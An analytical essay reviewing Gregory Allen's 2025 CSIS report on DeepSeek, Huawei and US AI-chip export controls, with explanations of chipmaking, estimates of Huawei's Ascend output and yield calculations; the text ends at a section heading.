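# Gregory Allen's 2025 CSIS report on DeepSeek, Huawei and US chip export controls

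## The report, its author and the background it assumes

The United States bans or requires licenses for the sale to China of AI chips (processors for training and running artificial intelligence models), the memory that goes into them, and the machines that make such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. On March 7, 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a long assessment of them by Gregory C. Allen, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Allen thinks that Washington ran the controls badly but that they still slowed China. He thinks a US lead in AI now depends on closing two routes by which Chinese companies can still get chips: smuggling, and domestic production by the electronics company Huawei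 and its partners.

### Allen's career and position

Allen headed market analysis at the space company Blue Origin, then spent three years at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he became director of strategy and policy and took part in talks with the Chinese government and military about AI. He joined CSIS in April 2022 (CSIS, 2022) and a year later became the first director of its Wadhwani AI Center. The center began with a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee (CSIS, 2023).

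He held that post when he wrote the report. CSIS (2025) named Aalok Mehta as the center's director in November 2025. By December 2, 2025, when Allen testified to a Senate subcommittee (*China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025), he was the center's senior advisor. He announced his departure from CSIS in April 2026, in the podcast episode *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*. His speaker page for SEMICON Taiwan, a trade event that September, lists him as founder and chief executive of Decision Tree Research, which studies the geopolitics of technology (*Mr. Gregory Allen*).

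Allen is an established supporter of the chip controls. His earlier CSIS work on them includes *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), and according to the SEMICON Taiwan page, *The Economist* placed his earlier work "very much at the center" of how US policy took shape. He told the Senate that denying China advanced chips, and the means to make them, was the most strategically significant US move in the AI race so far. The 2025 report strongly criticizes how officials carried out the policy but largely takes its aim for granted. CSIS takes no policy positions, and Allen told Congress that his views were his own.

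### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI subsidiary of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had built its own data centers for algorithmic trading. It released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers, and users of DeepSeek's free app could read those steps. Allen rates DeepSeek's models from that winter as broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024.

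By January 27 DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Investors feared a cheap Chinese rival and sold technology shares. Allen writes that Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* puts the loss at $593 billion, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street.

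Commentators in the United States and China concluded that the export controls had failed and that nobody needed huge numbers of advanced American chips to build good AI. Allen grants some of the first claim and rejects the second. He was writing for a new administration that had yet to settle its AI policy, and he wanted it to take DeepSeek seriously without giving up on the controls. He wavers a little on how much attention DeepSeek deserved. He calls the extraordinary attention justified in the report, but in later testimony to a House subcommittee, *DeepSeek* (2025), he called the media coverage out of proportion to the technical achievement.

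Huawei is in the title because of what its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told China's leader Xi Jinping on February 17, 2025. Ren said that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about China's lack of advanced chips, and that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency of over 70 percent across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. Allen thought policymakers should believe Ren, or at least plan as if they did.

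### The form and the argument

The CSIS report has a short introduction followed by 21 "key judgments", each a claim of a sentence or two with the supporting case beneath it. Most of the judgments are steps in a single argument.

Allen starts with DeepSeek's methods, which he considers real advances and in line with a long trend toward cheaper AI. He argues that cheaper AI does not reduce demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on smarter models and more users. American laboratories also cannot count on keeping their methods secret, because competitors can hire their staff, spy on them, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. So the lasting advantage shifts from "a secret that one keeps" to "an asset that one controls", by which Allen means data centers full of chips. Even a perfect copy of an American model needs chips to run, and it needs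 more as more people use it or it spends longer on each question.

If that is right, the contest turns on who has the chips, and the report's thesis follows. Allen sets two conditions for the controls to succeed:

- The United States must prevent large-scale smuggling of AI chips into China.
- It must prevent Huawei and SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer, from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips.

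The report gives far more space to China's domestic production than to smuggling. Ten consecutive judgments, the 11th to the 20th, deal with Huawei, its suppliers and its software. Allen expects both conditions to be "exceedingly difficult" to meet and says that controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts. In the last judgment, he writes that even very aggressive controls will not give American companies a lead of more than a year or two.

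Allen wants the United States to use that time to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever a human mind can) before China, and then to turn that lead into "more durable strategic advantages." He never says what those advantages would be, or why a one-year head start would be enough to secure them. This is the least developed part of his argument, though the value of the whole policy depends on it.

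### Unnamed sources, funding and reviewers

Much of the report draws on public material, such as DeepSeek's technical papers, Nvidia's financial filings and press investigations of smuggling. But Allen attributes the new facts about Huawei to "industry sources", "government officials" or simply "sources", and he warns that this part contains much previously private information. It covers how many chips TSMC made for Huawei's shell companies, how much memory Huawei had stockpiled, how well SMIC's production line was working, and how SMIC obtained American equipment that other Chinese firms had bought.

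Outsiders cannot check these claims directly or tell who made them. A toolmaker with sales to protect and an official who wants stricter rules would have different reasons to skew the same number, and the label "industry sources" does not show which of them Allen relied on. Some of the claims have partial support elsewhere. A Taiwanese official, also unnamed, had told *The New York Times* that the TSMC chips ended up with Huawei. But the *Financial Times*, citing two anonymous people, had published a figure for SMIC's production quality twice as high as Allen's, and Allen sided with his own sources. His congressional testimony is not independent confirmation, because he told the House subcommittee much the same things, with "told me" where the report has "told CSIS".

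The claims may still be right. Few people outside the industry could know such things, and Allen often indicates how sure his sources were. He writes, for example, that they "are under the impression" that the equipment had reached SMIC. But the numbers are best read as estimates from well-placed people, and later evidence is the fairest test of them.

According to the funding note, general support to CSIS paid for the work, with no direct sponsorship. Allen thanks five people by name for feedback on drafts: Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy; Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing power; and three CSIS colleagues, William Reinsch, Scott Kennedy and Navin Girishankar. He also thanks others who wished to remain anonymous. These readers are knowledgeable, but giving feedback does not mean they endorse the conclusions, and Allen does not say whether any of them knew who his sources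 were.

### How companies make an AI chip

Allen assumes that his readers know roughly how chips are made. They need that knowledge to follow his argument, because each export control acts on a particular step in the process.

Engineers at Nvidia or Huawei first design a chip's circuits in software, then send the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. Allen calls AI chips GPUs because they descend from graphics processors.

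The foundry works on wafers, thin discs of silicon 300 millimeters across. It coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometers (nm), and the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and export controls have kept it from ever shipping one to China. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing as a process node, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The number no longer measures any part of the chip, but a smaller number means a more advanced process that fits more circuitry in the same space. A foundry without EUV can still reach 7 nm by printing a single layer in several passes, which adds steps and chances for error.

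Lithography only marks the pattern. Etching machines then cut it into the material and deposition machines add new films, and the foundry repeats these steps many times to build up the layers. Inspection tools detect flaws, while metrology tools measure whether each layer has the right thickness and position. A foundry short of inspection and metrology tools struggles to find out what is spoiling its chips, so the shortage hurts quality as well as volume.

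The foundry then cuts the wafer into dies, the small rectangles that each hold one complete circuit. Huawei's Ascend 910B die measures 665.61 square millimeters. A wafer has the area of about 106 of these dies, but rectangles can't completely fill a circle, and CSIS estimates that about 80 fit. Yield is the share of those dies that work fully; the others work at reduced performance or not at all.

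Yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because defects land at random and a larger die is more likely to contain one. AI chips therefore have much lower yields than phone chips, even at TSMC, the best foundry in the world. Allen cites yields of over 90 percent for Apple's A12, a phone processor, and roughly 41.5 percent for Nvidia's AI chips, both on TSMC's 7 nm process at about the same period. A single defect rate can explain both. Nvidia's A100 die has about ten times the area of the A12, so it is defect-free only if ten A12-sized areas all are. If each area has a 91.5 percent chance of being defect-free, the whole die has a chance of 0.915¹⁰, or about 41 percent.

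A die needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. In a step called advanced packaging, the manufacturer joins the processor dies and the HBM into one unit, losing some more chips in the process. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, contains two 910B dies, so each finished unit uses twice as much of a wafer as a single 910B die.

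Finally, the buyer wires thousands of chips into a cluster. During training, when developers create a model, the chips must exchange results constantly, and slow connections leave them idle. Running a finished model for users, called inference, usually depends less on fast connections. Programmers also need software to spread the work across the chips. Nvidia's platform is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN. Customers who leave CUDA have to solve again many hard problems that it has already solved, which is one reason they stay with Nvidia even when another chip has good specifications.

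The Chinese companies below are those that Allen names in the report or in his Senate testimony.

| Link in the chain | Leading suppliers outside China | Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Huawei, Cambricon, Biren |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | None in March 2025 |
| Etching, deposition, inspection and metrology tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Naura, AMEC |
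| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
| Software platform | Nvidia's CUDA | Huawei's CANN |

### The export controls up to January 2025

Before 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, American policy let companies across the semiconductor supply chain sell a range of products and services in China. The first Trump administration began to close that market. It acted against the telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, and Allen also credits it with keeping EUV machines out of China; SMIC had reportedly ordered one that same month. Five later measures matter most for the report:

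- **August 2020:** The Commerce Department tightens its listing of Huawei, which cuts the company off from TSMC, for a time.
- **October 7, 2022:** BIS bars the sale to China of AI chips that exceed set limits on both processing power and interconnect speed (how fast chips exchange data), and restricts advanced chipmaking equipment.
- **October 2023:** BIS redraws the limits to catch the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia had adapted to fit the 2022 rule.
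- **December 2024:** A ban on selling advanced HBM to any buyer in China takes effect, four months after the plan leaked to the press.
- **January 15, 2025:** The Commerce Department announces the Foundry Rule, which puts advanced chip production on a white list, so that Chinese AI firms can no longer easily order from TSMC through shell companies.

The Netherlands added its own controls on DUV machines in mid-2023, by which time SMIC had already stocked up.

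The rules on chipmaking tools also differ in whom they cover. Some apply to the whole country, so no one in China may legally buy the tool. Others apply only to certain users or uses. For example, an American company may sell an etching machine to a Chinese factory that makes older kinds of chips, but not to one that makes 7 nm chips. Moving the machine from the first factory to the second requires a new license. To enforce this, American officials have to find out that someone has moved the machine, and Allen writes that the Chinese government often actively supports such evasion.

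## How well the chip controls had worked by 2025

DeepSeek says it trained V3, the large model it released in December 2024, on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could buy legally. Allen blames a badly designed rule for that. He also argues that the controls were already hurting DeepSeek, though some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests.

### The A800 and H800 loophole

A chip could escape the October 2022 rule by staying under just one of its two limits, processing power or interconnect speed. Government sources told Allen that officials knew the rule would stop sales of the A100, then Nvidia's best AI chip, and the upcoming H100. The officials assumed Nvidia would need years to develop a new chip that stayed under one of the limits, so Chinese buyers would fall back on the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017.

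Nvidia made the A800 by modifying finished A100s rather than designing a new chip. Defects are so common in advanced chips that designers include spare circuits and tiny electrical fuses, which the manufacturer can blow after production to shut off faulty parts. Nvidia blew fuses on the A100 to slow its interconnect and left its processing power unchanged. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, required both blown fuses and some light redesign.

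Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the year to October 31, 2023, though part of that was for chips with little use in AI. The news site *The Information* reported that almost nobody wanted to smuggle chips on a large scale while the A800 and H800 were on sale, because they performed so much like the originals.

Former officials told Allen that the administration had understood the problem by December 2022, and it changed the rule in October 2023. Allen describes a year of legal sales, which is fair for the two chips together, but the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* says the H800 was sold legally for nearly seven months. The H800 therefore went on sale in about March or April 2023, some months after officials had understood the problem, so a quicker correction could have kept DeepSeek's main training chip out of China.

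### What DeepSeek spent and what it owned

DeepSeek's V3 paper reports that the training run took 2,788,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the figure that alarmed investors. It covers only the final, successful run, not the hundreds of earlier experiments or the computing needed to run the model for users. DeepSeek was open about this, and Allen told the House subcommittee that nobody could fairly compare the figure with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American firms were spending.

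SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consultancy, published a very different figure. Citing anonymous industry sources, it estimated that DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a weaker model made for China. They also had 10,000 older A100s and had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

That is about 290 times the cost of the V3 run, but the two figures are compatible because the larger is the price of a fleet and the smaller is the rent for a single job. The job would take less than 12 days on 10,000 H800s. The $5.576 million is a good measure of how efficiently DeepSeek trains a model, but a very poor guide to the company's total costs.

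Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China, so DeepSeek would have good reason to hide any that it used. Allen still finds believable DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 on H800s. He cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that many of DeepSeek's techniques make most sense as ways to get around the H800's slow connections between chips. DeepSeek's programmers also controlled how the chips handled data by writing in PTX, a lower-level language than CUDA. This makes it likely that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but doesn't rule out that it used H100s for other work.

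Minutes leaked in July 2026 complicate the SemiAnalysis estimate. They came from a meeting between investors and Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, an article by Zhang Yushuo for the financial news service Yicai, reported that neither Liang nor the company had confirmed them. But an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told 李 and 温 (2026), for *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, that the minutes were genuine and that the meeting took place in May.

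The minutes put DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. SemiAnalysis had counted that many H100s and H800s alone more than a year earlier. SemiAnalysis may have overestimated, or some of the chips it counted may have belonged to High-Flyer. Liang may also have understated how many chips he had. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an August 2026 analysis of the minutes, he told the investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

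### Signs that the controls hurt

In July 2024, months before DeepSeek became famous, Liang told a Chinese interviewer that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." This is Allen's best evidence, since few people were better placed to know what was holding the company back.

Allen appears to mistake Liang's estimate of how far Chinese labs trail in technique for a measure of the chip ban's effect. He writes that, by Liang's account, the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same result, and he attributes this to using H800s instead of H100s. He repeated the figure to the Senate in December 2025. But in ChinaTalk's translation of the July 2024 interview, *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, Liang estimates that the best Chinese labs need twice the compute because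 their model designs and training methods are behind, and twice as much again because they get less out of their data. Neither estimate concerns the H800. Allen's reading could still be right if Liang applied the same figures to the chip restrictions in another interview.

DeepSeek also had to stop accepting new users for a while after its app became popular. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it more likely ran short of chips. He may well be right, but a shortage would be weak evidence about the effect of export controls. OpenAI, which can buy any chip it likes, limited use of GPT-4.5 at about the same time because it was short of GPUs, as Allen mentions.

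The 2026 minutes are better evidence. Liang said that DeepSeek wanted to build larger models and that only a lack of computing power stopped it. He estimated that the world's largest models use about 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at a time, while the largest Chinese ones use tens of billions. He said that training one of the largest would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, which DeepSeek couldn't afford even if it spent all its new funding of 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Money had therefore become a problem too, so the controls can't explain the whole gap in computing power.

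Supporters of the controls argued in early 2025 that it was too soon to judge them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) says the controls took full effect only in October 2023 and that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to reach users. If the legal limit stays fixed while Nvidia's chips improve, Chinese buyers fall further behind each year.

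Later measurements support this. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that Nvidia's data-center chips doubled in speed every 1.43 years on 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI. At that rate, a fixed limit leaves buyers more than four times further behind after three years. The researchers put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, and calculated that a recent loosening of US policy would cut it to 3.54 times.

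Chinese developers have also kept choosing foreign chips where they can get them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that still rely mainly on Nvidia. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that training the most advanced models still depended largely on recent Nvidia-class hardware that Chinese companies use through partners abroad. This shows how much they need such chips, and that the controls don't stop them from using chips in other countries.

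### Whether scarcity made Chinese labs more inventive

Angela Zhang, a professor at the Gould School of Law, thinks the policy backfired. She argues that China's efficiency gains are a direct response to the restrictions, and that by limiting China's access to chips the United States "inadvertently spurred its innovation". Allen agrees that DeepSeek favored techniques that suited the H800, because that was the most promising research open to it. But he thinks Zhang's argument fails for three reasons.

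Every leading AI company was already trying to get more out of each chip, with or without export controls. High-Flyer was obsessed with fast computing long before 2022, because a trading firm can make or lose money in billionths of a second. DeepSeek's gains also fit a long trend of falling costs, so Allen sees no sudden jump to attribute to the controls.

This shows that the controls didn't start the search for efficiency. They could still have intensified it, and Liang's account suggests they did, at least a little. He told the investors he wanted models people could afford when compute in China was scarce. He also said a lab with limited compute can train a larger model if it wastes less, and that big companies might not think this way. But he also gave a motive unrelated to the controls, that his staff are ordinary people who know what it is to pay for things.

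Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted research papers on saving compute, such as work on compressing models or running them on phones. They found that Chinese output rose relative to American output after the 2022 controls. They also studied the copying of language-model projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in the five weeks before and after four US policy announcements. Copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among developers they classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those they classed as American.

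Neither result is strong evidence that Zhang is right. The paper count is Chinese papers minus American papers, so it would rise with any general boom in Chinese AI research, even if the share devoted to efficiency never changed. The GitHub data don't record nationality, so Jin and colleagues used the hour of the day instead, which puts every European and Indian programmer into one of the two groups. One of the four announcements also came on December 2, 2024, the same month DeepSeek released V3, which gave programmers another reason to copy code. Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

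Allen's second reply is that Zhang should instead compare China's progress with how far it would have got with all the chips it wanted. He writes that leading Chinese firms were spending nearly as much on data centers as American ones before the controls, so China might already be ahead if the controls had never been imposed. In December 2025 he told the Senate that, without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips would possibly, "perhaps even likely", have been built in China.

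Allen is right to compare China's progress with what it would have achieved without the controls, but nobody can observe that alternative. It is hard to believe that more chips would have made DeepSeek worse. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that scarcity forced DeepSeek to look for tricks, but points out that nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would do better with 90 percent less computing power. Allen gives no estimate of how much better China would have done, only a judgment, in which he grew more confident between March and December.

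The third reply is that selling a chip to China leaves one fewer for other customers, usually American ones, because Nvidia has sold everything TSMC could make for it since the shortage began in 2022. Oracle cofounder Larry Ellison described a dinner where he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive to take more of their money.

This argument is good for as long as the shortage lasts, and the shortage showed little sign of ending in late 2025, when Google reported that even its eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use. If supply ever catches up, a ban on sales to China will cost Nvidia revenue without freeing any supply for American buyers. The argument is also weak for the first year of the policy, when Nvidia was selling China billions of dollars' worth of A800s and H800s, each of which took as much of TSMC's capacity as the chip it replaced.

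In his Senate testimony, Allen argued against a broader version of Zhang's claim, that controls speed up China's efforts to replace American technology. He thinks the difficulty of a technology predicts Chinese progress better than the presence of controls does. China came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, without any US controls on that equipment. Tesla helped build the Chinese electric car supply chain that its rivals now use, and more than 95 percent of the parts in its Shanghai cars are local. The Chinese company Naura makes equipment for both solar cells and chips, but China has advanced much further in solar cells because they are far easier to make.

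Allen grants that export controls increase China's desire for self-reliance, but he distinguishes this from achieving it sooner. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people, including its suppliers' staff, working full time to remove American technology from its production. YMTC was not yet under significant controls, but it acted out of fear, a year after Washington had moved against ZTE.

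That distinction is useful, but Allen's cases support only half of it. Solar cells and cars show that China can catch up without controls, but they don't show whether controls make it catch up faster, and the 800 engineers are evidence of more than a desire. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, has thanked the United States for its pressure and credits that pressure with the company's progress in chip design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*. However, he would be unlikely to say that the sanctions were working even if they were. The effect probably differs between technologies, as Allen suggests when he tells the senators that controls have both helped and hindered Chinese firms.

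### Why Allen trusts data centers more than secrets

Allen's main example of a secret that American companies can't keep is distillation, which lets a company learn from a rival's model at a fraction of what the rival spent. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Allen calls the evidence "quite strong", because the output of early versions of DeepSeek's model often identified it as ChatGPT. This suggests distillation, but people had already posted a great deal of ChatGPT's writing online, and that text could have been in DeepSeek's training data. OpenAI hadn't published its own evidence.

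Allen doubts that American companies have any good remedy, so his argument doesn't depend on this one case. Distillation breaks OpenAI's terms of service, but a victory in an American court would do little to a company in Hangzhou, and Chinese courts tend to side with Chinese firms. When the US memory maker Micron accused Fujian Jinhua of stealing trade secrets, Jinhua sued in its home province and won an order blocking the sale of 26 Micron products. Secrets also leak without theft. Liang visited San Francisco in mid-2024 and met researchers he knew, including some from OpenAI.

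In Allen's worst case, AI has the economics of the drug industry without the patents. A typical new drug costs a large company about $2.4 billion over 10 to 15 years, and other firms can copy it cheaply once the patent ends. Drug companies invest anyway because the patent protects them from copying for 20 years. AI developers would also face high costs and cheap copies, but without that protection, and investors might stop paying for new models.

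The comparison between AI models and drugs is limited, because a copied pill costs almost nothing to make while a copied model still needs expensive chips to run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, largely agrees with Allen about secrecy. He said in 2024 that closed models give only temporary protection, and that copying any technology still takes time and money.

Allen argues that cheaper AI won't reduce demand for chips. He cites the Jevons paradox, that people may use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. After DeepSeek's success, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced nearly 50 percent more spending on chips and data centers for 2025, and the price of renting H100 chips on Amazon's cloud rose.

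But the paradox applies only if demand rises faster than the price falls. Liang told his investors that at DeepSeek's prices, a further cut would add little use, and even doubling the price would lose little. He expects growth to come from models that can do new things. Lower prices alone therefore won't fill the data centers, but Allen's conclusion still holds because more capable models need more compute.

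Allen uses two growth rates from Epoch AI, a research institute, to show how fast AI is advancing. Better methods make training three times as efficient each year, and the computing power that developers use grows 4.6-fold. Multiplied together, these rates give 13.8-fold growth a year, which compounds to about 36,000-fold over the four years from the start of 2025 to the end of 2028.

The multiplication is correct, but Allen calls the result AI "performance" when it measures effective training compute, which is the computing power a developer using early-2025 methods would need to train the same model. The figure does not imply that a model will be 36,000 times as good at anything. His comparison with Moore's Law, which would give a factor of four to eight, is also uneven, because Moore's Law describes how much computing a dollar buys, while much of the 4.6 comes from companies spending more.

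Over four years, better methods give a factor of 3⁴, or 81, and more computing power gives a factor of 4.6⁴, or about 450. Chinese labs can expect to share in most of the gain from better methods because methods leak, so export controls can only reduce their share of the gain from computing power.

Allen is too optimistic about how quickly chips will improve. He writes that in coming years American firms will deliver chips that might be thousands or tens of thousands of times better. At the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a thousandfold improvement would take about 14 years.

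### A lead of "a year or two"

Allen expects the controls to gain no more time than this because China is good at smuggling, espionage and hiring as well as real invention.

According to the 2026 minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about one-twentieth of their computing power. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) gives the same figures from the same document. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives a range of six to 18 months for the Chinese industry as a whole. These are all Liang's estimates, and he was asking investors for money to buy chips. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by some months, and the American labs have stronger models that they haven't released.

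So the forecast has held, though any gap under two years would have satisfied it. Whether the gap has grown or shrunk is less clear. In March 2025, Allen judged DeepSeek's models to be roughly half a year behind. If he and Liang were both right, DeepSeek had fallen further behind by 2026, as one would expect if the controls have more effect over time. But these are two people's informal judgments of different models, which aren't enough to establish a trend. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, has also warned that the gap "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

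Epoch AI's growth rates allow a rough check of Liang's numbers. If effective compute grows 13.8-fold a year, a lab with the same methods as the leaders and one-twentieth of their compute should be about 14 months behind, which is within Liang's range. Long leads are hard to get because, at that growth rate, American labs would need about 190 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals to stay two years ahead. This calculation supports Allen's forecast better than his list of Chinese strengths does.

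## How Huawei could reach millions of chips, and what happened

Allen predicts that Huawei will have millions of Ascend chips "within the next year or two", which means by March 2027 at the latest. His prediction relies on dies that TSMC had already made, memory that Huawei had already bought, and rising output at SMIC's factory in Shanghai. The prediction has held up well for the number of chips. Huawei is still far behind Nvidia in computing power, and a shortage of memory has limited it more than Allen's estimate implies.

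### The dies from TSMC

Government officials told Allen that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies for Huawei's shell companies and that Huawei had all of them. Allen concludes that this was enough for 1 million 910C chips, which use two dies each.

Allen's own figures imply about 750,000 usable 910Cs, not a million, because industry sources told him that only about 75 percent survived advanced packaging. He mentions this loss but never subtracts it, and he repeats the figure of a million near the end of the report.

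The omission matters less than it might, because Allen's count of dies was probably too low. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, puts the number at more than 2.9 million. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, gives nearly 3 million, though he may be relying on the same research. After packaging losses, 2.9 million dies would make about 1.09 million 910Cs. Epoch AI also cites a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC dies inside.

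### The memory stockpile

The US plan to ban HBM sales leaked in August 2024. Industry sources told Allen that Huawei stockpiled enough HBM for at least a year of production before the ban took effect, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. He writes that the US government had in effect "settled on attacking without the surprise".

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million, more than half the stockpile, between December 2, when BIS announced the ban, and December 31, the deadline for full compliance. Keeping the plan secret would have helped, but BIS also needed to make the ban take effect immediately.

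A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips, roughly twice what Huawei is thought to have made in 2025. Allen's sources were therefore right about that year's supply.

### SMIC's output and the idle American tools

In late 2024 SMIC was producing about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. It had enough lithography machines to make far more, but it lacked American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and metrology.

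Allen's sources said that SMIC found those tools at two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and at Huawei's own plant in Dongguan. SiEn and Pensun had bought theirs legally, after telling American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm and that they had no ties to Huawei. They had too few customers to use everything they bought. One source described their strategy as "buy everything you can, while you can". The parties negotiated a sale in the last quarter of 2024 and completed it in early 2025.

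SMIC aimed to use this equipment to reach 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues forecast 45,000 a month at 7 nm and below by that date, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Their forecast, which they call conservative, makes the target Allen gives look reasonable, but it doesn't show where the tools came from.

If SMIC gave all 50,000 wafers to the 910C, the monthly output would be:

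- 50,000 wafers × 80 dies = 4 million dies
- 4 million × 20 percent yield = 800,000 fully working dies
- 800,000 ÷ 2 dies per chip = 400,000 chips
- 400,000 × 75 percent packaging survival = 300,000 finished chips, or 3.6 million a year

Allen's calculation stops at 400,000, and he notes that packaging would reduce the number. He also thinks SMIC is unlikely to give all its 7 nm capacity to Ascends, because Huawei needs some for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment, and SMIC has other customers. The 3.6 million figure is therefore an upper limit. On the same figures, each wafer yields six finished 910Cs, so a million chips a year would take about 14,000 wafers a month, or 28 percent of the target.

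The *Financial Times* reported a higher yield, about 40 percent, which would double the estimates to 12 chips per wafer and a maximum of 7.2 million chips a year. Allen suggests that the newspaper's sources counted dies that work at reduced performance.

Huawei wouldn't have had enough memory to reach even the lower ceiling. Each 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, so making 3.6 million a year would take 28.8 million stacks, more than twice the entire stockpile. Allen says he doesn't know how much HBM Huawei has, but he doesn't calculate how much this output would require.

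The calculation also leaves out production time. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported by Tom's Hardware. At that pace, wafers that SMIC started in December 2025 would become finished chips around August 2026.

### Checking the 20 percent yield

Allen doesn't test his yield figure, but a simple formula makes a rough check possible. If defects land at random, the share of dies with none is

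Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. The 910B die measures 6.6561 square centimeters. A yield of 20 percent therefore implies D = −ln(0.20) ÷ 6.6561, or about 0.24 defects per square centimeter.

The same defect density should predict the yield of a smaller chip. Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor measures 137 square millimeters, according to Epoch AI, so the formula gives a yield of exp(−1.37 × 0.24), or about 72 percent. Allen reports yields of 50 to 70 percent for the phone processors that SMIC makes for Huawei. If the 910B's yield were 40 percent, the formula would give 83 percent for the phone chip, well above that range.

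This favors Allen's figure over the *Financial Times*'s only if his range for phone chips is right, and he gives no source for it. The formula also underestimates the yield of large dies, because real defects tend to cluster and spare circuits can keep a defective die usable.

The calculation also helps explain why Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, has much smaller dies than the 910C. The 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each. McGuire points out that it has less processing power than its predecessor and takes this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling. At the defect density above, a 400-square-millimeter die would have a yield of about 38 percent. Around 140 would fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce more than 50 good dies instead of 16. The 950 uses a newer SMIC process, so its real defect density may differ, but Huawei had a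 strong reason to accept a weaker chip once it could no longer rely on TSMC. Epoch AI also thinks yield is the likely reason.

### How many chips Huawei made

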